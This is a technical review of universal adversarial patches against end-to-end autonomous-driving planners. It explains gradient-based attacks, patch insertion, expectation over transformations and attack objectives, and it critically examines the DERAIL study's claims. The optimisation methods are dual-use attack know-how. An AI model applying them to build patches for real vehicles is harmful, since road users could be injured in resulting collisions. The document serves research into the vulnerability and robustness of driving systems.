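# Universal adversarial patches against end-to-end driving planners

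## How an end-to-end planner chooses a path, and what an adversarial input is

An end-to-end driving planner is a neural network that takes in camera images and the car's state (speed, acceleration and a navigation command such as "left") and outputs a trajectory, which is a sequence of positions and headings for the car to follow over the next few seconds. A universal adversarial patch is a single image that covers a small region of the camera picture and stays the same from frame to frame. An attacker optimises its colours to make the planner's trajectories worse in many different scenes.

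Patches against image classifiers and object detectors date from 2017 and 2018. Research on patches against current planners is recent and limited. Much of the available data comes from *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026), which tested an attack named DERAIL on four published planners. Understanding the results takes some knowledge of how such a planner chooses a path and how researchers grade it.

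### From camera images to a trajectory

Conventional driving software uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path around them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes the drawbacks: engineers have to write the interfaces between modules by hand, and a detection error can grow as it passes to later modules. End-to-end models replace the modules with one network, which often learns by imitating recorded human drivers.

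Older end-to-end models often output a steering angle directly, sometimes with throttle and brake values, and updated it at every time step. A trajectory planner instead plans several seconds of motion at once, and a separate controller computes the steering needed to follow it.

A network can learn to produce a single trajectory by regression, which minimises the distance to the path the human driver took. This works badly when there is more than one good path. If half the drivers in the training data pass a parked lorry on the left and half pass it on the right, the path with the smallest average error runs into the lorry. Many current planners avoid this averaging by picking one of several candidate trajectories.

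Bouzidi and colleagues describe a sequence of steps that all four of their target planners use to choose a trajectory. Pictures from the front-left, front and front-right cameras are cropped and stitched into one panorama, which goes into an image encoder, a deep network that turns pixels into features (lists of numbers summarising what lies in each part of the picture). The planner rearranges these features into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid over the ground around the car as if seen from above, in which each cell holds numbers describing that piece of road. Because trajectories are also paths across the ground, the network can look up the features at the points each candidate trajectory would cross.

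The planner then chooses from a set of candidate paths. A learned part of the network called the scoring head uses the features to compute a score ℓ(v) for each candidate v, and the planner returns the candidate with the highest score. No later step in these planners checks the chosen path against geometry or physics, so a path that runs through a pedestrian will be returned if it has the highest score.

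To change the planner's choice, an attacker has to overcome the decision margin, which is the difference in score between the chosen candidate and a rival. If braking behind a van scores 4.1 and keeping speed scores 3.9, the margin is 0.2. A change to the image that lowers the first score by slightly more than 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount makes the car keep its speed instead of braking. The same small disturbance would usually make a steering-angle model steer slightly wrong, whereas a planner that picks from a list either keeps nearly the same path or jumps to a different manoeuvre.

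Bouzidi and colleagues express this as an inequality. If a change of size d in the features can move any score by at most L·d, then the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2L·d, so a switch requires d > m/(2L), where m is the margin. They present this condition as sufficient for a switch, but their derivation shows only that it is necessary, because L is a worst-case bound and a given change may move the scores by less. Evidence that real margins are small therefore has to come from experiments, and they report that faint pixel changes flipped the selected trajectory in every scenario they evaluated.

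### The four planners in the evidence

*DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics, began with a diffusion model. This kind of network learns to recover clean examples from noisy ones, so it can generate new examples from noise. The model had two faults when used in the ordinary way. Its twenty denoising steps cut the speed from 60 frames a second to 7, and trajectories that started from different noise ended up nearly identical.

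*DiffusionDrive* gives the planner a better starting point. It groups the human trajectories in the training data into 20 clusters and uses the centre of each as an anchor. The planner adds a little noise to every anchor, refines all 20 in two denoising steps using the scene features, and gives each refined path a confidence score. It outputs the highest-scoring path as eight waypoints over four seconds, and runs at 45 frames a second. A successor, *DiffusionDriveV2* (2025), treats each anchor as a driving intention.

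Bouzidi and colleagues describe the candidate set as fixed and independent of the image. In DiffusionDrive, that is true of the anchors but not of the refined paths, so an altered image can change both the candidate paths and their ranking. The published model also receives data from a laser scanner (LiDAR), which an attack on camera images does not change.

The other three planners belong to one family, GTRS, short for Generalized Trajectory Scoring. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, built it at NVIDIA and Fudan University and won the NAVSIM v2 Challenge with it. Its scorers work from a vocabulary, a large stock of ready-made trajectories, and grade each entry on several matters, such as collisions and staying on the road. The attack paper and the design paper describe the variants differently:

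| Planner | As attacked | As its designers describe it |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 anchors, two denoising steps, one scoring head | The same |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 stored trajectories, one head that scores resemblance to human driving | A diffusion generator of 100 proposals, with no scorer of its own |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 stored trajectories, several safety-related heads | 8,192 stored trajectories plus the generator's proposals; training on rotated camera views |
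| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 stored trajectories, several safety-related heads | Training on 16,384, half of them dropped at random in each batch; final choice from 8,192 plus proposals |

In the original design, GTRS-DP only proposes trajectories, and when Li and colleagues tested it without a scorer, they picked a proposal at random. An appendix to the attack paper instead describes a hybrid that combines a stored vocabulary with a diffusion component. The GTRS-DP results therefore concern the version that Bouzidi and colleagues ran, which drove poorly even before any attack. In the unattacked scenes of their main test of pixel changes, it caused collisions 11% of the time, compared with 1% for DiffusionDrive.

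A smaller mismatch is that Li and colleagues' scorers compare trajectories directly with image features, and only the generator uses the bird's-eye-view map. The argument about margins still holds because the scores depend on the camera images either way.

### How NAVSIM grades a trajectory

All four planners were tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded city driving. Its paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), explains that most recorded driving is too easy to be informative, so the benchmark drops scenes in which holding a constant speed and heading scores above 0.8. It also drops scenes in which the human driver's path scores below 0.8, often a sign of faulty labels. About 103,000 samples remain for training and 12,000 for testing.

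The score is the PDM Score, or PDMS. Bouzidi and colleagues expand this as "Planning Decision-Making Score" and call the evaluation closed-loop. In *NAVSIM*, PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same scoring function, and the simulation is non-reactive. The planner receives one set of sensor data and returns one trajectory. A controller then steers a simulated car along it for four seconds while the other road users replay their recorded movements, whatever the car does. *S2Planner* (2026) and *BLUE* (2026) describe the procedure the same way.

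The looser usage is common, though; *FlowR2A* (2026) also uses the phrase "closed-loop log-replay simulation". A closed-loop test of a planner normally requires the car's motion to change what its cameras see, but here the loop runs only between the controller and the simulated car.

For each scene the formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it causes one with a road user and 0.5 if it causes one with a static object. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays within the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based reference planner could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if, at any moment, the car would be too close to hitting another vehicle if it kept its current speed and heading. C (comfort) compares acceleration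 and jerk with fixed limits.

If the car behind the van follows at a safe distance and makes 80% of the possible progress, it scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1)/12 = 0.92. If it follows too closely, TTC falls to 0 and the score falls to 0.50. If it hits the van, the score is 0 regardless of progress.

Because of the weights, a needless emergency stop that loses all the progress and comfort points can still score 5/12, about 0.42, if nothing else goes wrong. *NAVSIM* also does not count being hit from behind by another vehicle as the car's fault. Harm from sudden braking is therefore harder to find in PDMS than harm from driving into something.

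Papers often report the score as a percentage. On that scale, the human drivers' own trajectories score 94.8 on the test scenes, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 20.6. A small network that receives only the car's own state, and no images, scores 65.6. This last score is a rough baseline for judging attacks, because a planner that falls far below it is doing worse than one that gets no images.

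*S2Planner* cautions that the formula applies to single scenes, not to averages over a dataset. For example, putting DiffusionDrive's published averages into the formula gives 85.4, but its actual mean score is 88.1. This is presumably because the same bad scenes pull down several averages at once, and the formula then penalises them repeatedly.

The attack paper's formula contains an extra term for driving in the correct direction, which the original lacks. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the extended score in NAVSIM's second version also includes driving direction, but as a factor that multiplies the total, as collisions do.

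### Where planners stand in 2026

DiffusionDrive's score of 88.1 was a record only among planners with the same image encoder; *NAVSIM* lists the winner of the benchmark's 2024 challenge at 91.3. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a newer diffusion planner, scores between 92.2 and 92.9 over five training runs. *Driving on Registers* (2026) uses only camera input and reaches 94.6, nearly the human score, with the help of simulated training data.

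Recent planners still choose from scored candidates. *TrajMoE* (2025) builds on GTRS, DiffusionDriveV2 keeps the anchors and adds reinforcement learning, and SparseDriveV2 is subtitled "Scoring is All You Need for End-to-End Autonomous Driving". The main alternative is the vision-language-action model, which adds driving to a large model trained on images and text. Hu and colleagues sort these models into four kinds by whether they write the action as text, regress it, select it from candidates, or generate it by diffusion or similar means. A planner that writes or regresses its waypoints has no scoring head, so an attack cannot change which candidate scores highest. Such a planner may well be vulnerable in other ways, but the results on the four planners above don't show whether it is.

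Near-human benchmark scores are also weak evidence of safety in rare situations. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) ran DiffusionDrive through simulated near-crashes in which the car's actions changed what its cameras recorded next. It collided in 37.5% of them without any attack on its images.

### Adversarial inputs

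An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or harmful output, often with a change that a person would overlook. Random changes to an image are seldom as effective, because an attacker uses the model's gradient to choose what to alter.

A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes as each of its inputs increases slightly. Engineers train a network by computing the gradient of its error with respect to its weights, then adjusting the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of a measure of harm, such as how far the planned path swerves out of its lane, with respect to the pixels. The planner's choice of the top-scoring candidate path has no useful gradient, because a small change in the scores either leaves the choice the same or switches it abruptly to another path. When computing the gradient,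 attackers therefore replace this choice with a smooth average of the candidates weighted by their scores (the softmax relaxation).

Computing the gradient exactly requires white-box access, which means access to the model's full architecture and weights. Anyone who downloads an open research model has it. Bouzidi and colleagues assume it in their main experiments to measure how vulnerable the design is to the best-informed attacker a defender should plan for.

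Tiny changes to an image can have a large combined effect because an image contains so many values. A colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels has 4.32 million. Suppose, for illustration, that brightness is measured from 0 to 1 and each value shifts a decision margin by one millionth per unit of brightness. Moving every value by 0.03 in the harmful direction then shifts the margin by about 0.13. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about two thousand times smaller.

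Projected gradient descent is a standard way to find the harmful directions. (In an attack the procedure climbs, since the aim is to increase the harm.) Starting from the unaltered image, the attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel value one small step in the direction that its sign indicates, cuts back any value that has strayed beyond a set limit, and repeats. The cutting back is the "projection". In symbols, with δ for the accumulated change, α for the step size, ε for the limit and H for the measure of harm:

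δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇H(δ)), −ε, +ε)

The repetition matters because the gradient itself changes as the image does, and one big step would follow a slope that no longer holds.

Bouzidi and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8/255. Digital cameras commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3% of the full range. By default they altered only the front camera's images, and the altered images look nearly identical to the originals.

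This kind of attack is a per-frame perturbation. The harmful image changes depend on where the vehicles and lane markings are, so the attacker must compute them again for each new frame. Each computation took one to two seconds on the graphics card that Bouzidi and colleagues used. The attacker must also be able to write the changes into the camera feed before the planner reads it.

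## What makes a patch universal

With a universal patch, the attacker does not need to compute anything while the car drives or break into the camera feed. The attacker chooses the patch's colours in advance, and the patch covers only a small region of the view, so it can be placed on a surface in front of the camera. Research on image classifiers arrived at the fixed pattern and the small region one at a time.

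### Origins in image classification

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern of faint pixel changes could make a classifier mislabel most photographs. Earlier attacks had solved a new optimisation problem for every picture. They put two conditions on the pattern v:

size(v) ≤ ξ, and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ for images x drawn from μ

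Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives image x, μ is the distribution of images under attack, ξ caps the size of the pattern, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The algorithm went through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the pattern left a photograph's label unchanged, the algorithm added the smallest change to the pattern that would alter the label, then cut the pattern back to within the cap.

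"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed patterns for six networks from 10,000 photographs, with each pattern changing pixel values by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The patterns changed the networks' labels for 78% to 94% of 50,000 photographs not used to compute them. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, still fooled one network on more than 30% of the new photographs. Shuffling the photographs before the computation produced quite different patterns that also worked, so a network has more than one universal pattern.

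An attacker still had to add such a pattern to every pixel. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced part of the picture with a patch that could contain any colours, which they optimised over random photographs, positions, sizes and angles. A classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. After they printed the patch as a sticker and put it on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. Inserting a picture of a real toaster was much less effective.

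"Adversarial Patch" (Brown et al., 2017) called its patch universal because it worked against any background. The paper found that a patch that had to work in every picture and position, on a network the attacker had not seen, needed to be significantly larger than one made for a single known picture and network. For a single known picture and network, changing one pixel of a 32-by-32 image was often enough.

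Brown and colleagues thought the patch worked because a classifier must assign one label to the whole picture, and the patch was more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to detect a toaster without its other detections being affected. But *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods, describes a later patch that suppressed every detection in an image without overlapping any of the objects. A small patch can therefore affect a network's output well outside the pixels it covers. A planner, which returns one trajectory for the whole scene, has no obvious protection against this.

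### Two properties, four combinations

Researchers applied both ideas to driving. *DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) optimised one printable billboard image against steering models. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) computed one faint pattern for the whole camera image. *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) used a roadside screen whose picture changes as the car approaches. The table sorts these attacks by the two properties.

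| | Whole image | Small region |
|---|---|---|
| **Recomputed for each frame** | Per-frame perturbation: the main pixel attack of Bouzidi and colleagues | One-pixel changes to single pictures; the nearest driving example is the adaptive screen of Patel and colleagues |
| **Fixed** | Universal perturbation: Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues; in driving, Zhang and colleagues | Universal patch: Brown and colleagues; in driving, Zhou and colleagues and the patches of Bouzidi and colleagues |

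Whole-image patterns are usually faint because a strong one would be obvious, but faintness is optional for patches. Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches that had to stay close to a chosen starting picture, and these kept much of their effect.

A pattern can work across many frames without being physically realizable. In one experiment, Bouzidi and colleagues computed a single faint pattern, added it to every front-camera picture, and took its success as a demonstration that physical attacks are feasible. The experiment does show that an attacker doesn't need to compute a new pattern for each frame. But a printed object in the street can't alter the whole picture, including the road and sky, so the evidence on physical attacks has to come from their experiments with patches.

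### Universal over which scenes

The classifier definition carries over to planners with a few changes. Let s(x) be the driving score of the trajectory planned from the unaltered images of scene x, and sₚ(x) the score when patch p is in view. For a given planner, the patch is universal over a set of scenes D if

P( s(x) − sₚ(x) ≥ h ) ≥ 1 − δ for scenes x drawn from D

and p is the same image throughout. (Its apparent size and angle still vary with the car's position.) The new quantity h is the smallest drop in score that counts as harm.

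Setting the threshold h too low makes the test nearly meaningless. Bouzidi and colleagues count any drop in score as a success, and by that measure even patches of random colours succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, although they hardly changed the average score. Zhang and colleagues instead set thresholds for steering error and count how many frames of a clip exceed each one.

Requiring most scenes to go wrong is stricter than requiring a lower average score, which is what attacks on planners generally optimise for. A patch that causes a collision in one scene out of ten and has no effect in the other nine lowers the mean score by about a tenth, but it does not meet the definition unless δ is at least 0.9.

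The published patches seem closer to this example than to the classifier patterns. The patches of Bouzidi and colleagues harmed DiffusionDrive most across the logs, raising its collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and lowering its mean score from 0.91 to 0.79. A collision with another road user sets the score to zero, so the extra collisions alone can explain most of that loss, and the score probably fell little in most scenes. So when driving researchers call a patch universal, they mean that the attacker optimises one image over many scenes and uses it unchanged, not that it works in most of them.

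### Grades of universality

How general a universal patch is depends mainly on D. A narrow D contains only the frames of one drive past a billboard. A wider D includes repeated drives through one place, as in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) made patches for chosen locations in a driving simulator.

| What the pattern has to work across | Where researchers tested it |
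|---|---|
| Frames of one drive | Zhou and colleagues (billboard); Zhang and colleagues (whole image, one clip at a time) |
| Repeated drives through one location | Wong and colleagues |
| Scenes of one recorded log | Bouzidi and colleagues (patches) |
| Scenes or logs not used to make it | For photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Brown and colleagues; for logs, none of the driving studies in this table tested a patch |
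| Models not used to make it | For classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Brown and colleagues; for planners, Bouzidi and colleagues with whole-image patterns only |

According to the attack paper's appendix, Bouzidi and colleagues made a separate patch for each log, although the main text describes "a single universal patch across all scenes". They optimised each patch on the log's usable scenes, tested it on those same scenes, and averaged the results over the logs. The reported figures are consistent with this. Every success rate in their all-log patch test is a multiple of 1/67, and they used half of the benchmark's 136 logs, so each log apparently counted as one case.

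Each log is also fairly small. Bouzidi and colleagues estimate that the 136 logs hold 3,000 to 5,000 scenes that can be scored, or between 20 and 40 per log, and they dropped scenes without a suitable vehicle nearby. In a typical log, each patch therefore had to work on a few dozen scenes at most, all from one drive and all used to make the patch. They also say they evaluate patches trained on several logs, but the universal attacks in the section they point to are whole-image patterns.

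Testing on unseen logs would be a real improvement if the logs were different enough. The 136 logs come from only 16 recording sessions, each with one car on one day. Two logs from the same session may well share streets, weather and camera, so a convincing test would use logs from sessions that played no part in making the patch. The driving patches have so far met a lower standard than the work they are named after, because Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Brown et al. tested on new photographs from the start.

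A patch might fool many planners at one junction, or one planner at every junction, so generality across models and generality across scenes are separate properties. In image classification, they went together to some extent. The patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed to work across images on one network also changed 39% to 74% of labels on other networks. We can't assume the same for planners.

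### Street corners and screens

A patch made for one street corner still counts as universal if D is limited to the views that cars have as they approach that place. Wong and colleagues made such a patch by driving the target agent through a chosen place several times to collect pictures and optimising the patch on them. They then left it unchanged while the agent drove through again. Even those views differ a good deal. As Zhou and colleagues point out, each frame has a different optimal perturbation, so a single printed image has to compromise between them.

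The corner is a harder test than the log in one respect, because the agent steers itself on each new run and its cameras may not see exactly the images used to make the patch. Bouzidi and colleagues tested their patch on the same images they used to make it. A patch with a low grade can still do harm, since an attacker who can choose the place doesn't need it to work anywhere else. The wider grades matter more for judging whether someone could make one patch and distribute it for use in many cities, as Brown and colleagues feared for their sticker.

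The adaptive screen covers a small region, but it isn't a universal patch because its image isn't fixed. In Patel and colleagues' design, a camera on the billboard estimates the approaching car's position and heading, and the picture on the screen changes to match. They aimed to make a simulated car follow a path of the attacker's choosing, which requires a particular steering angle at each point of the approach. *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same kind of continuously adapting video.

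The 2019 attack by Patel and colleagues isn't strictly recomputed for each frame, so the first table lists it only as the nearest example. The attacker has no access to what the car's camera records. Patel and colleagues simulated the car's approach step by step and produced a set of pictures, each tied to a position of the car. The same sequence still made the car change lanes and crash when they added heavy rain and traffic to the simulation.

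Only one of the two scenarios needed a sequence of images: steering a straight-driving car onto the wrong side of the road, where a single image failed. In the other, one still image was enough to make a right-turning car carry straight on, and it also worked at dusk. That still image counts as a universal patch for that approach, even though a screen displayed it. A practical check is whether a printed copy would have the same effect.

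*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a borderline case, JackZebra, in which a screen switches among several precomputed patches. Each patch is fixed, but the choice between them depends on how the car responds, so the attack as a whole is adaptive and a single printed patch could not replace it.

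## How a fixed patch appears in changing camera images

A printed patch keeps the same colours, but the pixels it fills in a camera image change from frame to frame. As the car approaches, the patch appears larger, moves across the image and may tilt. To optimise a patch on recorded images, an attacker needs a function that reproduces these changes.

### Inserting a patch into an image

The insertion function takes a patch p, a camera image x and the location of the surface carrying the patch. It returns an altered image x′ in three steps.

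The first step is projection, which works out where points on the surface appear in the picture. This requires knowing where the camera is mounted and which way it points. A point that lies X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears at column u and row v:

u = f·X/Z + u₀, v = f·Y/Z + v₀

Here (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the picture and f is the focal length in pixels, which is larger for lenses that magnify more. Because of the division by Z, halving the distance doubles an object's width and height in the image and quadruples its area. In one recorded drive used by Zhou and colleagues, the billboard grew from 51 by 51 pixels to 155 by 156, about nine times the area.

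The second step is resizing. The patch's pixel grid rarely lines up with the image's, so the function computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby patch pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, uses the four nearest.

The third step replaces the pixels beneath:

x′ = m·r(p) + (1 − m)·x

where r(p) is the projected and resized patch, and the mask m is 1 for pixels that the patch covers and 0 everywhere else. Inside the patch nothing of the original picture remains. A perturbation, by contrast, adds a small amount to pixels that are still there.

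### How gradients reach the patch

The attacker needs to know how a small change in each patch colour would affect the harm. The chain rule of calculus gives this by multiplying the slopes of all the steps in between, from the harm back through the planned trajectory, the scores, the image features and the camera image to the patch. If any step has a slope of zero, the product is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Rounding colours to whole numbers is one such step, because a tiny change in a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same.

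*ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark of patches against image classifiers, points out that the function inserting a patch into an image is differentiable because it is a sum of differentiable functions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) uses an even simpler property. Once the viewpoint is fixed, every image pixel is a weighted sum of pixels of the printed pattern, plus a constant for the background, so each weight is the rate at which the image pixel changes with that pattern pixel. If an image pixel is the average of four patch pixels, and brightening that image pixel raises the harm at a rate of 0.8, then each of the four patch pixels receives a gradient of 0.2.

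Only the steps that process the patch's colours need to be differentiable. The steps that calculate its position can include rounding and yes-or-no choices, because the position doesn't depend on the colours.

### The simulated placement on vehicles

In the DERAIL study, Bouzidi and colleagues pasted their patch into NAVSIM's recorded camera images. They call the attack physical, but they did not print or film a patch. The recordings include a three-dimensional box around each surrounding vehicle. For each scene, the researchers projected these boxes into the camera image and chose the closest suitable vehicle ahead, by default between 5 and 10 metres away. They centred the patch on the vehicle and resized it to half the width and half the height of the vehicle's box in the image, so that it covered a quarter of the box's area.

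The projection therefore determines only the patch's position and size. The patch is a flat, upright rectangle that overwrites whatever was there. This is a fair approximation for the back of a car straight ahead, which faces the camera squarely. On a surface turned 45 degrees away, a real patch would look about 30% narrower, and its far edge would look shorter than its near edge.

The simulated patch also has no fixed physical size. It is larger in metres on a bus than on a car, and the square design stretches to match the shape of each box. The closest vehicle can change during a log, so the patch may be on a van in one scene and a taxi in the next. The test therefore represents a street where many vehicles carry copies of one patch, each resized to fit. An attack using a single printed sheet on one vehicle would be harder.

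Wong and colleagues used a fuller projection for their patches in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They gave each patch a fixed physical size, calculated where its corners lay relative to each camera, and warped the patch to fit those corners. A patch lying on the road then looks flattened and narrower at the far end, as it would to a real camera. Gradients still pass through the warping.

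### How large the patch is in the planner's input

Such a patch fills little of the picture. For example, suppose a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high is 10 metres directly ahead, with a patch half as wide and half as high as the car. If the front camera's focal length is 1,500 pixels, which is an assumption and not a published value for these cameras, the patch is 1,500 × 0.9/10 = 135 pixels wide in its picture and about 113 pixels high.

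The software shrinks the three-camera panorama to 1,024 by 256 pixels before the planner receives it. The amount of shrinking depends on the original picture size, which Bouzidi and colleagues give as 1,600 by 900 pixels, but Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give as 1,920 by 1,080.

| Size of each camera picture | Distance | Patch in the planner's input | Share of the input |
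|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 by 900 | 10 m | 44 by 34 pixels | 0.6% |
| 1,600 by 900 | 5 m | 88 by 68 pixels | 2.3% |
| 1,920 by 1,080 | 10 m | 34 by 28 pixels | 0.4% |
| 1,920 by 1,080 | 5 m | 68 by 56 pixels | 1.4% |

The larger picture size is probably the right one, because the cropping that Bouzidi and colleagues describe would then leave a panorama of 4,096 by 1,024 pixels, exactly four times the planner's input in each direction. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) reports the same cropping for two other planners. With the smaller size, the panorama would have the wrong proportions and the software would have to stretch it. With either size, the patch fills at most a few percent of the input, whereas a perturbation of the whole front picture covers about half of it.

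Shrinking also removes fine detail. Bouzidi and colleagues optimised a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 in all. With the larger camera pictures, the patch fills only about 950 pixels of the planner's input when it is 10 metres away, so each covers roughly 70 patch pixels. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels would blend into a nearly even grey.

At 10 metres, one input pixel covers about 2.7 centimetres of the patch, and black and white stripes much narrower than that merge. At 5 metres, the limit is about 1.3 centimetres. A pattern of 2-centimetre stripes would therefore appear in the planner's input at 5 metres but disappear at 10. In a distant view, neighbouring patch pixels also receive nearly the same gradient, because they contribute to the same input pixel.

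### Expectation over transformations

A pattern optimised for one exact view tends to be fragile. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial images often stopped working after a slight rotation or change of viewpoint, which suggested that real systems might not be at much risk. Athalye and colleagues showed otherwise with a method they named expectation over transformations. The attacker chooses a distribution T of random changes, such as rotations and changes of size, and optimises the average effect over all of them. For a patch, with H again standing for the measure of harm, the aim is to find

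p* = arg max E[ H(t(p)) ], with t drawn at random from T

E is the average over the random draws, and H(t(p)) is the harm when the patch is changed by t and added to the image. In the original version, H was the log-probability of a wrong label chosen in advance, and Athalye and colleagues subtracted a penalty for visible differences from the original object. Brown and colleagues optimised their toaster sticker with a variant of this method that drops the penalty.

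Athalye and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 photographs, each with a random wrong label as the target. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of randomly transformed views. They then treated the rendering of a three-dimensional object as another transformation and optimised the colours on the object's surface. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle made this way as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints, and as a turtle in only 2. It labelled a baseball as an espresso, the intended target, in 59 of 100.

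A pattern that works across many images does not necessarily work across viewpoints. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were no more inherently robust to viewpoint changes than ordinary ones. A patch for driving must work across both, so Bouzidi and colleagues average over the scenes of a log and over random rotations, shifts, size changes and shears (which slant a rectangle into a parallelogram).

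A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image, since one pattern has to work in more views. The method also doesn't guarantee that the patch will work in views outside the chosen distribution. Bouzidi and colleagues do not report how large their random transformations were, so their results don't show the range of viewpoints over which the patches work.

### What one random sample does to the gradient

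Attackers can't compute the average over every possible rotation and size exactly, so they estimate it by sampling random changes at each step and averaging their gradients. Athalye and colleagues used several dozen renderings per step for their three-dimensional objects, reusing many of them between steps to save time. Bouzidi and colleagues describe a single random sample per step.

The gradient from one sample is unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average, but any single sample can be far off. Suppose that brightening one patch pixel increases the harm at an average rate of 0.1 over all views, and that the rates in individual views follow a bell curve around this average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient from one random view then has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging n independent views divides the typical error by √n, so the average of 25 views has the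 wrong sign only 16% of the time.

A noisy gradient can still produce a good patch if each step is small, because over many steps the errors largely cancel while the consistent part of the gradient adds up. In DERAIL, each update also averages gradients over the scenes of a log. If every scene gets its own random draw, an update over 30 scenes includes 30 different transformations, so the noise may be lower than "a single sample" suggests.

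### What the geometric changes leave out

DERAIL applies four random geometric changes to the patch, which are rotation, shifting, resizing and shearing. These keep a rectangle's opposite sides parallel, whereas the sides can converge in a perspective view of a tilted surface. The changes also leave the colours as they are, but a real camera would record different colours from the ones the attacker computed.

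| What is missing | Effect on a real patch | Treatment in other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Sun, shade and dusk change its brightness and tint | Athalye and colleagues varied brightness at random; Zhou and colleagues measured the colour shift in filmed footage |
| Camera response | Exposure and sensor noise alter the recorded values | Athalye and colleagues added random noise |
| Print colours | Printers cannot produce every colour, and copies differ | Athalye and colleagues simulated random colour errors; Zhou and colleagues penalised unprintable colours |
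| Blur | Limited resolution softens edges and mixes them with the background | Wong and colleagues softened the patch and blended it into its surroundings |
| Occlusion | A pole, a pedestrian or another car hides part of it | Zhou and colleagues mention debris on a billboard but do not simulate it |

Pasting a patch into a camera image can get occlusion wrong. If a cyclist is riding between the camera and the chosen vehicle, the pasted patch covers the cyclist, whereas the cyclist would hide part of a real patch. A planner could then drive worse simply because the paste removed a road user from view. Bouzidi and colleagues also pasted a patch of random colours in the same place for comparison, which helps to separate this effect from the effect of the optimised pattern.

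The missing colour effects are large enough to matter. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a pure yellow that a camera might record with red and green values of 200 instead of 255. This shift of 55 steps on the 255-step scale is nearly seven times the largest change that Bouzidi and colleagues allowed in their per-frame perturbations. A patch can still work after such a shift, since its own colours differ by far more, but only if its effect does not depend on exact colour values.

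Athalye and colleagues found significant colour errors even in state-of-the-art commercial 3D printing, and overcame them by including such errors in the distribution of transformations they optimised over. Brown and colleagues did not optimise their sticker for printing, and suspected that this was why it worked less well on a phone app than in their digital tests. In CARLA, a patch that Wong and colleagues optimised without allowing for lighting failed to stop the car. The DERAIL patches have not been tested under any of these conditions, so their measured effect is best read as that of a perfectly reproduced, evenly lit and unobstructed patch.

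## What the patch is optimised to do

To follow a gradient, an attacker needs a measure of harm that changes smoothly with the planned path. The PDM Score is unsuitable because it hardly changes as the path moves closer to another car, then drops to zero when the two touch. Attackers therefore optimise a smoother substitute, called the objective. Published objectives differ in the information they require and in how much damage they cause.

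### Raising the training loss

The simplest attack increases the errors that training reduces:

H = L(f(x′), y)

Here f is the planner, x′ is the altered image, L is the training loss, and y is the ground-truth labels, the correct answers stored with the recording. When Bouzidi and colleagues ran this attack, the loss combined errors in the planned trajectory, a map of the road, and the detection of nearby road users. The labels therefore had to include the human driver's future path, the true map, and a box around each road user.

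Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, applied the idea to UniAD, a planner with separate modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction and planning. Their objective adds up the five losses:

H = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

Adding noise to both the camera images and the data passing between modules raised the collision rate from 0.32% to 4.33%. A patch can act only through the images. An earlier method with the same limit, which altered each image separately, raised the rate to 2.27%.

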